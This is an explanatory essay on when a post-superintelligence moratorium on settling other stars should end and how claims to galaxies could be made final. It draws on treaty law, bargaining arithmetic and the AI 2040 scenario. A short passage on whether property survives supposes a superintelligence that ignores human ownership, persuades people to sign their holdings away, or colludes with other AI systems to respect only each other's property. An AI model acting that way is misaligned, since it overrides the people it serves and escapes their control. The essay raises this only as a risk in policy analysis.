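# When a moratorium on cosmic expansion should end, and who may say that claims are settled

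## What a moratorium on cosmic expansion would be

A moratorium on cosmic expansion would be a temporary ban on settling anywhere beyond the solar system, or claiming or using resources there. A few writers on the long-term future have proposed one for the years after the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). They worry that whoever first launches probes to other stars could determine who owns most of the reachable universe before anyone has worked out how to share it or what to do with it.

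No such moratorium exists. The literature on it is small and recent, and much of it consists of essays and forum posts from 2025 and 2026. *Space governance*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts 400 to 500 people who work directly on space governance, but fewer than five who research it with the very long-run future in mind.

### Self-replicating probes

Schemes for settling distant stars on a large scale rely on self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes. These are small uncrewed craft that land on an asteroid or planet, copy themselves out of local material, and then build whatever else their instructions specify. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what such a project would need. They put the part that copies itself at 30 grams, partly by analogy with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a large tree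 that uses sunlight to make more acorns. As an upper bound they kept 500 tons, the weight of a cautious 1980 design.

Most of a probe's launch mass is needed for braking at its destination. A probe that carries a 30-gram payload at 99% of the speed of light and brakes with antimatter rockets would weigh about 5 kilograms. With nuclear fission rockets, the probe would weigh 35 tons and travel at half the speed of light. Fixed launchers at home would supply the initial push. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to start settling the whole reachable universe.

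Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives an even lower figure. Less than a minute of the sun's output would supply the minimum kinetic energy for ten billion one-kilogram probes, roughly one for each reachable galaxy. This excludes braking fuel and spares to replace probes lost to collisions with dust. At 99% of light speed, such probes would reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade and most reachable galaxies in 30 billion years.

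These are all calculations about machines nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why we see no aliens, and astronomers still use the idea for that purpose. For example, Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports a new model of probes spreading between galaxies, which deliberately leaves out the engineering. The physics seems to permit the project, but it is much less certain that anyone could build the replicator.

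### Why a launch could be hard to undo

A probe travelling near the speed of light is practically impossible to chase. If it leaves at 99% of light speed, even a radio message sent one year later takes 99 years to catch up, and by then the probe is 99 light years away.

A message could still change what the probe does after it lands. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's essay for Forethought, describes probes that would build an array of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. But only those whom the probe was built to obey could revise the plan this way, so a rival who objects to the launch gains nothing from it.

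Taking a star system from its first occupant might also be very hard. MacAskill calls this "defense-dominance", meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. If so, the first distribution of star systems could last indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would then lock in the advantage of the groups that were strongest at launch, and an auction would do the same for the richest. A more principled procedure could also go wrong, and the mistake would last just as long.

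The case for defence-dominance is plausible but weakly supported. Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, argues in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that an attacker 100 light years away sees the defender as it was a century ago and must wait another century to learn whether a strike worked. Stone guesses that a defender needs about a fifth of the energy the attacker uses. The same post describes newly arrived settlers as vulnerable for perhaps 20 years, until they have built a large array of solar collectors around their star. If so, a claim becomes secure some time after arrival, and two groups who arrive at about the same time might well fight over it.

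### Why anyone thinks this is urgent

In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that humans would plausibly have the necessary technology within "the next few millennia". MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could shorten the wait drastically. They argue that once AI systems do most research, a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade, and robots that build robots could expand industry at a similar pace. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a forum post that builds on their work, concludes that settling space within two decades is no longer implausible.

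That conclusion requires more than a century of progress in a decade. If replicating probes are several thousand years away at the old rate of progress, a single decade like that would not be enough to develop them. The argument holds if progress keeps accelerating, or if "millennia" was a generous upper limit rather than a forecast. Either could be true, and since a treaty takes years to negotiate, advocates want to start before they find out.

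They also give different reasons for the delay. The forum post stresses the risk of moral error. Almost every past society did things that later generations found appalling, and settlers who are confidently wrong about what matters could spread their mistake across galaxies. The post therefore proposes a pause in which people think about ethics with help from AI.

Other writers are more worried about physical danger. The central argument of Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) is that small risks add up across many star systems. Suppose some technology could destroy an entire galactic civilisation, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of space that would spread at the speed of light. If each of N independent star systems has a probability p of triggering it, the chance that at least one does is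 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million and N at a billion, the expected number of triggers is 1,000 and the chance of escaping is effectively zero. Stone therefore thinks a system of government able to prevent this may have to be in place before the first settlers leave.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that at least one such hazard exists and that star systems act independently. Stone's personal guess is that there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. Someone who thinks physics allows no such hazard can reject this motive for a moratorium and still accept the one about moral error.

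Some also fear a race to other stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes competitors who burn up the resources of whole stars to push their probes slightly closer to light speed, though it concedes that nobody knows how much a race would waste. Stone doubts that the contest for power will be decided in interstellar space. In the post on the three stages of competition, Stone attributes about 70% of the influence over the long-term future to the struggle for control of Earth, about 30% to control of the sun's energy, and almost none to the race to other stars. Whoever controls the sun's energy could stop everyone else's probes. If that is right, a ban that covers only launches out of the solar system comes too late to prevent domination by a single power, and limits on resources nearer home would be needed too. Stone still calls unchecked competition over the galaxy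 a moral catastrophe, because of the conflict and hazards it would bring.

### The proposals of 2025

In a March 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that countries agree to ban launching probes to settle other stars, "at least temporarily, or without widespread approval". The ban was meant to give society time to use superintelligence to deliberate about settlement before it began. They also recommended that missions beyond the solar system go ahead only with a high degree of international consensus.

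The two halves of the quoted phrase describe different rules, and the paper leaves both options open. A temporary ban ends for everybody at once, whereas an approval requirement can stay in force forever while missions are approved one by one.

MacAskill returned to the subject that August, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), with a list of forms that restrictions on space resources could take:

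- outright bans on owning or using certain types or quantities of resources;
- approval rules, under which a state or company needs multilateral consent before it claims or uses anything;
- non-binding agreements, such as the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for cooperation in space;
- widely shared norms with no legal text behind them.

Any of these could be temporary, or could take effect only after a specified trigger. MacAskill's examples of such "if-then" triggers are the start of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) and the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of Earth's. He says less about what should end a restriction than about what should begin one, mainly expressing a general preference for laws that lapse unless they are renewed.

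The most specific suggestion is a clause in any new space law or treaty that would require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims to own anything there. An alternative version would allow only journeys that inspectors have verified as scientific. MacAskill thinks an advocate could get the clause included without much resistance, but warns that the essay's ideas are not deeply vetted and that many may turn out to be misguided or harmful.

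Existing law restricts less than a moratorium would. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids "national appropriation" of outer space but does not necessarily rule out settlements or the use of resources. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, reads the article as covering interstellar space too.

States may find it hard to agree on anything stronger. 80,000 Hours points out that serious delays sometimes need an infeasible amount of agreement, given the money and military advantage at stake. It also suggests that governments may concede more easily on questions that seem very remote, because they care little about such distant gains. MacAskill similarly says that the relevant parties now regard rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years as vanishingly unlikely. But a promise that was easy to make because nobody expected to need it will come under strain once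 somebody has a probe ready to launch. An early clause might set a useful default, but it would not supply an enforcer, the body or AI system with the power to stop launches that break the moratorium.

### What it would mean for the ban to end

The end of a moratorium could mean that launches become lawful, that ownership becomes final, or that the enforcer's mandate expires and nobody polices expansion any more. Ownership becomes final when claims are settled, which means that the relevant parties accept them and can no longer reopen them at will.

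These can happen at very different times. Suppose a treaty allows launches from 2100 but lets an international court revise every title until 2300, when titles become final. Suppose too that each probe carries a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stays more powerful than anyone in the new colony, enforces a short list of prohibitions, and lets no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Forethought's 2026 essay takes this idea from a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once all reachable star systems are settled and the galaxies have drifted out of contact. If they did, their mandate would last tens of billions of years.

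The dates also constrain one another. If settled systems are as hard to conquer as MacAskill suspects, the court's power to revise titles after 2100 matters only if the nightwatchman will enforce its rulings. Otherwise, ownership becomes final in practice soon after the first probes land, regardless of the treaty's terms.

An end condition is the event, finding or date that ends the moratorium. One candidate is a negotiated allocation, which is an agreement on who may use which resources beyond the solar system, or on how to decide this. The parties would then launch under terms they had already agreed.

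Another condition for ending a moratorium is sufficient knowledge of what is valuable and of the dangers of expansion. This idea underlies the "long reflection", a proposed period without irreversible steps. The nightwatchman essay suggests waiting until close to technological maturity, when nearly all physically possible technologies have been developed, because only then would the designers know what to guard against.

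The third candidate is a fixed date, with or without a chance to renew the ban. Anyone can check whether the date has arrived, even if the questions that motivated the ban are still open.

Some writers oppose any general ban. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, warns that sceptical arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that such a pause might never be lifted.

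Ending the moratorium too early lets people divide the universe while they still understand it badly. *Carving up the future* compares this to the quick deal in which Spain and Portugal divided the lands across the Atlantic, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese today. But if the moratorium never ends, humanity is confined to one star, and *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* points out that almost all the resources anyone can ever use lie outside the solar system.

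## Ending the moratorium when the resources have been divided

If a moratorium on expansion exists to prevent a race, it is no longer needed once the parties have divided the resources. If every party knows which galaxies it will receive, or at least what fraction of them, a party that launches ten years before its rivals takes nothing from them, because everything outside its share belongs to someone else. It also has little reason to burn up a star to arrive slightly sooner. On this view, the moratorium should end on the day a negotiated allocation takes effect.

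80,000 Hours leans the same way. Because long delays are hard to agree on, its profile calls it especially promising to work out in advance how to allocate property in space and resolve disputes over it. The condition is also fairly easy to check, since treaty ratifications are on record, whereas people could argue for centuries about whether humanity has reflected enough. It also gives anyone impatient to launch a reason to negotiate.

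Fixed shares remove the motive to race only if nobody can keep more than their share, so the enforcer has to stay in place after the ban ends. Like the ban, the agreement on shares probably has to cover the solar system too. Forethought points out that a country could take the unowned resources near the sun and get roughly a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth, enough to outgrow everyone else without fighting a war.

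### The division in *AI 2040*

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors recommend the scenario but do not expect it to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. It covers the division of space only in an epilogue and in a supplement titled "Space Governance Plan", which the scenario's website files under "Speculative Analysis".

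*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains why. The scenario's writers feared that discussing galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. According to the post, by the time anyone divides the resources, people have given AI systems they trust the final say over nuclear weapons, while elected and unelected leaders still run day-to-day policy. Superintelligences then solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions and advise governments on how to settle the stars.

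Delegates negotiate a treaty, and everyone receives a "ticket" to part of the universe. A commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's Alignment Forum announcement, puts the average ticket at one ten-billionth of everything within reach. People may sell their tickets for assets on Earth. Slavery and torture are illegal everywhere. Nightwatchmen on the probes might enforce property rights so that no colony could "seize space resources that belong to others", as Forethought quotes the supplement. Critics of the epilogue also mention a possible waiting period before anyone may sell and a plan to reserve 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically.

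So in this scenario, the parties solve the problem of enforcement before they divide the resources. Without AI systems that all sides trust, the same treaty would depend on rivals keeping their promises.

### What would make a claim final

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has had to decide when a division of territory is final. In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), Cambodia and Thailand both claimed an ancient temple. A 1904 treaty between France and Siam, as Thailand was then called, set the border along the watershed. French officers later drew a map with the temple on the Cambodian side, and Siam accepted copies without protest. Thailand did not object even after a survey in the 1930s showed that the border on the map did not follow the watershed.

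The Court ruled for Cambodia by nine votes to three. It wrote that when two countries establish a frontier, "one of the primary objects is to achieve stability and finality". Neither is possible if one side can challenge the line whenever it finds a mistake.

*Libya/Chad* (1994) concerned the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of the Sahara that Libyan troops had occupied. A 1955 treaty between Libya and France, then the colonial power in Chad, had set the border, and either side could end the treaty after 20 years. The Court held that the border would remain even if the treaty lapsed, because a boundary has "a permanence which the treaty itself does not necessarily enjoy". Libya withdrew its troops within four months.

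This ruling could matter a great deal for an allocation of the universe, because ambitious treaties often don't last long. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START limits on nuclear weapons together lasted a few decades, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If shares in the universe expired along with the treaty that created them, everyone would start preparing for the next race. Under the rule in *Libya/Chad*, the shares would stand even if the treaty's institutions collapsed.

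Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state leave a treaty, in rare cases, when circumstances have changed fundamentally since it agreed, but excludes treaties that establish a boundary. In the *Aegean Sea* case between Greece and Turkey (1978), the Court said that this exclusion also covers boundaries on the continental shelf, where a coastal state has rights to resources but not full sovereignty. Claims to galaxies would resemble those rights more than sovereignty over land, because the Outer Space Treaty forbids national appropriation. But no court has extended the exclusion to outer space, so the drafters of an allocation would have to state in the text that it is final.

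Finality in this sense only prevents a party from reopening the matter alone. Two neighbours can always move their border if they both want to. A settled claim to a galaxy would work the same way. It would need:

- a formula for the shares, accepted by enough of the parties;
- a map, or a procedure for resources that nobody has mapped;
- a way to resolve disputes;
- a rule that nobody may reopen the shares at will.

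The Antarctic Treaty would fail this test, since it froze the rival claims without settling them.

For unmapped resources, drafters could borrow from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company that applies to mine the deep seabed may have to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then picks one and reserves it for developing countries or for its own mining arm. The company doesn't know which site it will lose, so it has a reason to value both honestly.

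A final ruling doesn't guarantee peace. Thai and Cambodian soldiers fought near the Preah Vihear temple between 2008 and 2011, and fighting returned to the border in 2025. The International Court of Justice's 1962 judgment on the temple still stands in law, but compliance depends on factors outside a court's control.

### Why a party would settle for a share

A party with a 20% chance of winning a winner-takes-all race might be offered a guaranteed 20% of the universe if it stays out. Whether it should accept depends on how much more it values a large share than a small one.

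Suppose first that the value of a share is its square root, so that each extra galaxy matters less than the one before. The guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 0.447. The race is worth 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0, which is 0.2. The party should take the deal, and should take any guaranteed share above 4%, because √0.04 is also 0.2.

If a share's value is proportional to its size, the guaranteed 20% and the race are each worth 0.2, so this party has no reason to prefer either.

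If five identical parties race and all have square-root values, each needs a little over 4% of the resources to prefer a deal. That adds up to about 20%, which leaves some 80% to bargain over. If all have proportional values, their minimum demands add up to 100%, which leaves nothing to bargain over. They still gain from a deal if racing is wasteful. For example, if fighting and spent fuel would destroy a tenth of the resources, racing is worth only 18% of the total to each party, less than the 20% that an equal split guarantees.

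People who mainly want a comfortable life are probably closer to the square-root case, or have returns that diminish even faster, since a second galaxy would add little to their comfort. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible is close to the proportional case. A less obvious example is someone who wants to live as long as possible. A mind that runs on a computer needs energy for every year it lives, so a thousand galaxies might sustain it for about a thousand times as long as one would. The easy bargain therefore depends on how many of the parties can satisfy their aims with a modest share.

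### Bargaining before anyone knows who is strongest

Suppose the five parties with square-root values have equal chances today and could agree on 20% each. A year later, it turns out that one of them has a 60% chance of winning and the others have 10% each. Racing is now worth 0.6 to the leader, while a guaranteed 20% is worth 0.447, so it would reject the deal it would have signed a year earlier and demand at least 36%. A leader with proportional values would demand at least 60%.

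This is a good reason to start early on a legal framework for property claims in space, as Forethought recommends. But a party that would refuse the deal after learning it was the strongest has just as much reason to break a deal it has already signed, so the early bargain holds only if the enforcer can stop that party.

The parties may also know more about their relative strength than the example assumes, and a country that expects to win has less reason to want insurance against losing. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, how rivals might fight back, and how this could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China. However, launch capacity from Earth is a poor measure of who could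 settle other stars, since robots might one day build the probes out of asteroids.

On 3 November 2026, US President Trump proclaimed an aspiration to settle the solar system "and beyond" (Smith 2026, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*). *Trump calls for space development on election night* (Novelly 2026) quotes a call for "a permanent presence by American citizens" in outer space. Neither statement is a claim to any star, but each such declaration makes it harder for a later president to accept a small share.

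A badly chosen formula could even start the race sooner. If shares will reflect each party's power at the time of the negotiation, everyone has a reason to gather as much power as possible beforehand. The supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges the danger that people would spend the intelligence explosion competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. A formula based on something nobody can still change, such as each country's population in some past year, would avoid this, but the strongest parties would like that kind of formula least.

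### Parties that refuse

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If all five parties in the example must sign, the last one can demand almost 84% of the universe, because the other four would each prefer slightly more than 4% to returning to the race. In practice the others would probably refuse out of anger or pride, and a single veto holder would then have kept the ban in place.

States nevertheless usually seek unanimity when they negotiate about space. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) works by consensus. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, dates the first of six planned extra meetings on space resources in general to 24 September 2026. In practice, these talks concern the Moon and asteroids, where far less is at stake than a galaxy.

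The drafters could instead let the agreement take effect once enough parties have joined. Plan A proposes something similar for AI, in which the United States and China make the deal between themselves. Other countries join later as observers with little real vote, and in return they get access to AI systems and part of the wealth. If only two countries can build probes, an agreement between them would stop the race for now. But others may be able to build probes later, and they would have little reason to respect a division that left them out. Reserving a full share for every country that has not signed would weaken their complaint, and they would gain nothing extra by holding out.

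### Dividing what nobody has mapped

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. By June 1494 Spain and Portugal had signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the non-Christian world along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. They had accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean, which Columbus insisted was Asia, and no maps of what they were dividing.

Most of the trouble that followed came from what the negotiators did not know. Nobody could measure longitude well enough to find the line, and the treaty did not specify where the two halves met on the far side of the globe, so both crowns claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands of present-day Indonesia. In 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim. Later measurements showed that the islands had been on Portugal's side. In 1750 the two crowns abandoned the line and largely recognised what each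 had occupied. France and England had never accepted the line, and nobody had consulted the people who lived in the lands it divided.

Dividing resources by percentage requires less knowledge than drawing boundaries, because a party can be promised 20% of whatever exists before anyone knows what exists. But someone must still decide which galaxies make up the 20%. The reachable universe contains roughly 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, so ten billion ticket holders would get about two large galaxies each on average. In a random draw, some would do far better than others. Giving everyone a small fraction of every galaxy, or a share of the income from all of them, would make the results more equal, but everyone would then have billions of co-owners.

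A formula for dividing resources can't protect people from being wrong about what matters. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement asked why the delegates in the scenario don't have their AI systems work out moral philosophy before negotiating the treaty. An author replied that AI systems might well be able to solve nearly all of these problems, and that handing most of them over would be right in practice. The treaty in the epilogue was meant to show concretely what a solution might look like. This seems a reasonable defence of the epilogue, but it means accepting that a division should wait for better knowledge of what is valuable. Ending the moratorium would then require both that knowledge and agreement on the shares.

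Another commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that anyone should give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, even under rules against slavery and torture. The defenders reply that live-and-let-live has worked better than religious war, and that no group of settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. That prediction might have been safe before AI, but a believer could now tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful forever, and others might do the same to show that they are just as loyal.

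### Permanent inequality

Treating a division as final protects it whether or not it was fair. In *Libya/Chad*, the Court upheld the border even though it was a colonial one drawn by outsiders.

In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, everyone starts with a ticket but may sell it. Since July 2026, critics have complained that the rich could therefore buy up galaxies with the fortunes they happen to hold when superintelligence arrives, and that the resulting distribution would last indefinitely. The poor would still be very rich by today's standards, but if owning more galaxies means living longer, someone with one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand.

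Critics also worry that if people believe everyone will keep forever whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives, they'll take reckless risks to get rich first and fight safety measures that might delay their gains.

How much of the universe the rich could buy depends on the price of the tickets. Suppose the tickets are together worth as much as everything people own on Earth, about $500 trillion. Each of the 20 billion galaxies then costs about $25,000. If the richest 1% own 40% of Earth's assets and spend it all, they can buy about 40% of the universe. If the tickets are worth ten times as much, they can buy only 4%. A commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* similarly doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

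That argument assumes that people know roughly what they are selling. In the 1990s the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the industry. A ticket to a galaxy that nobody will reach for millions of years might sell for very little too. Such low prices would also make the settlement less secure. If the buyers paid less than 1% of Earth's assets for the entire universe, a government a thousand years later could call the sale a swindle and take the galaxies back.

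The critics would forbid all ticket sales, along with loans secured on a ticket and thousand-year leases. Similar laws already stop people in most countries from selling a kidney and Americans from signing away their Social Security benefits. A ban on ticket sales would prevent concentration, but it would also block trades that leave both sides better off, such as when someone with no interest in space sells a ticket to buy a bigger house. A long waiting period before the first sale is a weaker remedy that leaves the choice to the owner. I would not expect either remedy to work unless the enforcer could detect disguised sales.

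### Releasing the resources in stages

The resources could be divided in stages. By its critics' account, the supplement to *AI 2040* floats the idea of distributing 10% now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. People could correct the mistakes of one round in the next, and those born later would get a say. But if the delays kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would be distributed after ten billion years, when the expansion of the universe will have carried many galaxies out of reach, so a workable schedule would have to be faster.

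An alternative is to allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and decide on each further shell of 1,000 light years later, through a competition or some civic process. This would leave far more undecided, since the first sphere contains about ten million stars, less than a trillionth of the reachable universe, and the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2,500 shells away.

Shells also force the settlers to wait. Probes at 99% of light speed would reach the edge of the first shell after about 1,010 years. If people on Earth took 1,000 years to decide who gets the second shell, their message would arrive 990 years after the probes did. Someone would have to keep the settlers from crossing the boundary until the message arrived.

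Staged release gives up part of the protection that a full division offers. Suppose the five parties split the first tenth of the resources equally and later race for the other 90%. The party with square-root values and a 20% chance of winning is then guaranteed 2%, and it values this arrangement at 0.2 × √0.92 + 0.8 × √0.02, or about 0.305. It values an outright race at 0.2 and a full division at 0.447. Dividing a tenth of the resources therefore secures about 40% of the benefit of dividing them all.

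Dividing the resources in rounds still leaves most of the universe to race for after the first round, so the moratorium would have to stay in force for everything not yet allocated. The winners of the first round could use their gains to dominate the second unless the rules handicapped them. The rules would also have to deal with people who copy their own minds to increase their numbers.

### Whether property would survive at all

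All these schemes assume that humans will still own things after superintelligence arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that AI will change the world so much that normal property relations "will lose all meaning".

Sceptics argue that property has always rested on force. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, and the Spanish took it because they could. A superintelligence with goals of its own would have no more reason to respect a land registry than the Spanish had to respect Aztec ownership. If it did respect contracts, it could probably persuade people to sign everything away. A group of such AI systems might recognise one another's property and ignore ours. Even a benevolent superintelligence might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

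The reply is that AI companies are trying to build systems that follow published rules and obey the law. If they succeed, existing ownership could carry over without anyone planning it. A chief executive who wanted to seize everything would have to rewrite those rules without staff, shareholders or the government preventing the change. Sceptics doubt that training methods developed for chatbots will work on a superintelligence. They also suspect that, although a lone executive would fail, a whole company could be tempted to seize everything.

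A hostile superintelligence would end a moratorium as easily as it would void a treaty, so this doubt is not a reason to prefer some other end condition. But the enforcer's job becomes much harder once the ban is over. It has to watch billions of galaxies to protect titles, rather than one solar system to stop launches, and news of a theft could take millions of years to reach the neighbours. Forethought would probably oppose its own nightwatchman proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code. If nobody can provide those guarantees, the parties would have to trust settlers to respect the division long after anyone could force them to.

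## Ending it when enough is known about values and dangers

Some writers would end the moratorium only when people know much more about what is worth doing with the universe and which technologies could wreck it. Agreeing on how to divide the resources would not provide either kind of knowledge. Twenty owners with equal shares could all make the same moral mistake, and one of them could destroy the others' property.

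### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the moral version of this condition in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then have time to "reflect upon what we truly desire" before choosing among possible futures, a period Ord calls the Long Reflection.

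MacAskill had described the idea two years earlier, in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. In one, he imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years "debating and working on these issues" and doing nothing in the meantime about moving to the stars. He hopes they would find a goal that people with very different values can all support. If they could not resolve some disagreements, part of civilisation could pursue art and ordinary flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss.

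The proposed length varies widely. 80,000 Hours' summary of that interview gives hundreds or thousands of years, while a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute gives perhaps tens of thousands. In a second interview, MacAskill suggests "a million years or something". Ord, in a comment under Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, puts the ideal at thousands of years. Ord calculates that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

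These figures mostly reflect how long their proponents think humanity can wait. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours in an 80-year life, and most people would think seven hours well spent on choosing a career. But nobody has estimated how long the work would take. Ord is optimistic because humanity made a lot of progress in ethics over the last 3,000 years, even though very few people had the freedom to think about it. With more people, more time and no traps, Ord expects the process to succeed.

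Dai, a computer scientist, doubts that time is the main thing people lack. Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, chase status, and fall for flattery and plausible-sounding arguments. Fixing these flaws could take a very long time and might fail. Ord treats existential security as a condition for starting the reflection, but Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until these flaws are largely fixed, because overconfident people may decide to stop reflecting early. This is a serious problem for any end condition that depends on people judging that they have thought enough.

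Ord meant the reflection to happen before superintelligence exists, with help from safer tools such as theorem-proving software, and believes MacAskill did too. Ord reads Hanson as objecting that the reflection would freeze all new technology. Ord denies this, saying it would hold back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. A moratorium that begins when superintelligence arrives keeps only part of this plan, because humanity will already have taken one of those two steps, but humanity will have far more help with the reflection.

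### Compressing it into years

Bentham's Bulldog argues that help from AI could shorten the time needed to learn enough about values and dangers. The essay builds on Forethought's claim that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade. Once AI systems can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of AI-assisted thought might achieve more than humans could in 1,000 years. Supporters call this period of thought a "deep reflection".

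MacAskill's ten billion people, thinking for 10,000 years, would put in 100 trillion person-years. Doing as much thinking in five years would take 20 trillion people, or 20 billion AI systems that each think a thousand times as fast as a person. An economy that captured a good part of the sun's energy might run that many. Far fewer might also be enough, since most of what ten billion people say in a debate repeats what others have said.

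AI may not be able to speed up all of the work. A child born into a new kind of society still takes about 20 years to grow up and form a view of it. People also have to accept the conclusions. If AI systems did a thousand years' worth of philosophy by March and the public had to vote on the conclusions in December, most voters would be taking them on trust. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems, "Figure out what's right and then do that." On this view, it is better for AI to supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences while people make the judgements, or hand them over only gradually.

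Disagreements in population ethics, the study of how to value larger and smaller populations, show how much is at stake. Suppose settlers fill a galaxy with a trillion people whose lives each score 1 on a welfare scale. Under totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, the galaxy is worth plus one trillion. Under critical-level views, each life counts only by how far it lies above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 3, each of these lives counts as minus 2, and the same galaxy is worth minus two trillion. Philosophers take both theories seriously. Someone who fills a galaxy because they accept the wrong theory could make things far worse than if they had left it empty.

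None of this assumes that moral truth is objective. As *For A Deep Reflection* points out, someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still expect careful thought to produce more of it.

### How anyone would know it had finished

The clearest sign that the reflection was over would be that people had converged on one moral view and were highly confident both in the view and in how to act on it. They might converge because there are moral facts and they have found them, or because one view appeals to almost everyone who thinks about it for long enough.

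Agreement would be better evidence if it came from groups that had worked separately. Suppose five groups each choose among ten moral theories. If they chose at random, the chance that all five would pick the same one is 1 in 10,000, so a unanimous result would almost certainly have a common cause. That cause could be the truth, but it could also be a shared upbringing or AI advisers that all learned from the same text.

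Groups that start from similar values may also diverge. One commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that the outcome of reflection depends on the order in which people learn things, because everything they learn changes how they take in what they learn next. Someone who reads world history before Western philosophy may reach different conclusions from someone who reads them in the opposite order. MacAskill said that if well-informed people with vast amounts of time failed to converge, a right answer would seem less likely to exist.

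Even a stable conclusion might not persuade those who have to live with it. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter says people often react to such schemes by worrying that a version of themselves that had thought for 1,000 years might be so alien that they would not want to adopt its values. The commenter proposes simulating many lines of reflection, having the future selves try to help the present one, and acting only where their values agree. That would exclude conclusions that only one line of reflection had reached, even if they were correct.

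A weaker stopping rule requires only that people's views become stable and compatible. One group might want its galaxies full of art and another might want wilderness, and each could accept what the other did. The parties could then negotiate a division as in the previous section, except that they would know what they wanted the resources for. Dividing the resources fails when one group considers another's ideal an atrocity. The totalist and the critical-level theorist above can't settle their dispute by taking a galaxy each, because the critical-level theorist objects to what happens in the totalist's galaxy.

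The reflection could instead end when people have answered a list of key questions. The list might include whether digital minds can be conscious, whether value in the universe has an upper limit, how to treat any aliens, and which physics experiments are too dangerous to run. This would give researchers something definite to work on. But whoever writes the list decides in advance what matters, and the most important question may be one nobody has thought of yet. For example, a list written in 1700 would probably have included several theological questions but nothing about digital minds.

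The remaining suggestion is to measure how much people still change their minds in response to new information and arguments, and to continue the moratorium for as long as they do. If reflection satisfied none of these rules, the parties would need a fallback they had agreed on beforehand, such as a vote.

### When opinion goes quiet

The moratorium could end when surveys show that people have mostly stopped changing their minds. This test needs no theory of ethics, but stable views can still change when people learn something new. Suppose a panel states every year what it thinks people should do with other galaxies, and the moratorium ends after ten consecutive years in which fewer than 2% of the panel change their view. The share who change falls from 14% in the first year to 3% in the sixth, then stays below 2% for the next ten years. The moratorium ends after year 16, and the first probes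 leave. In year 17, researchers discover that a common kind of digital mind suffers, and 19% of the panel change their view.

More people changed their minds in that one year than in the quiet decade, whose yearly figures total 10.7%. By then, nobody can recall the probes unless the probes were built to obey them.

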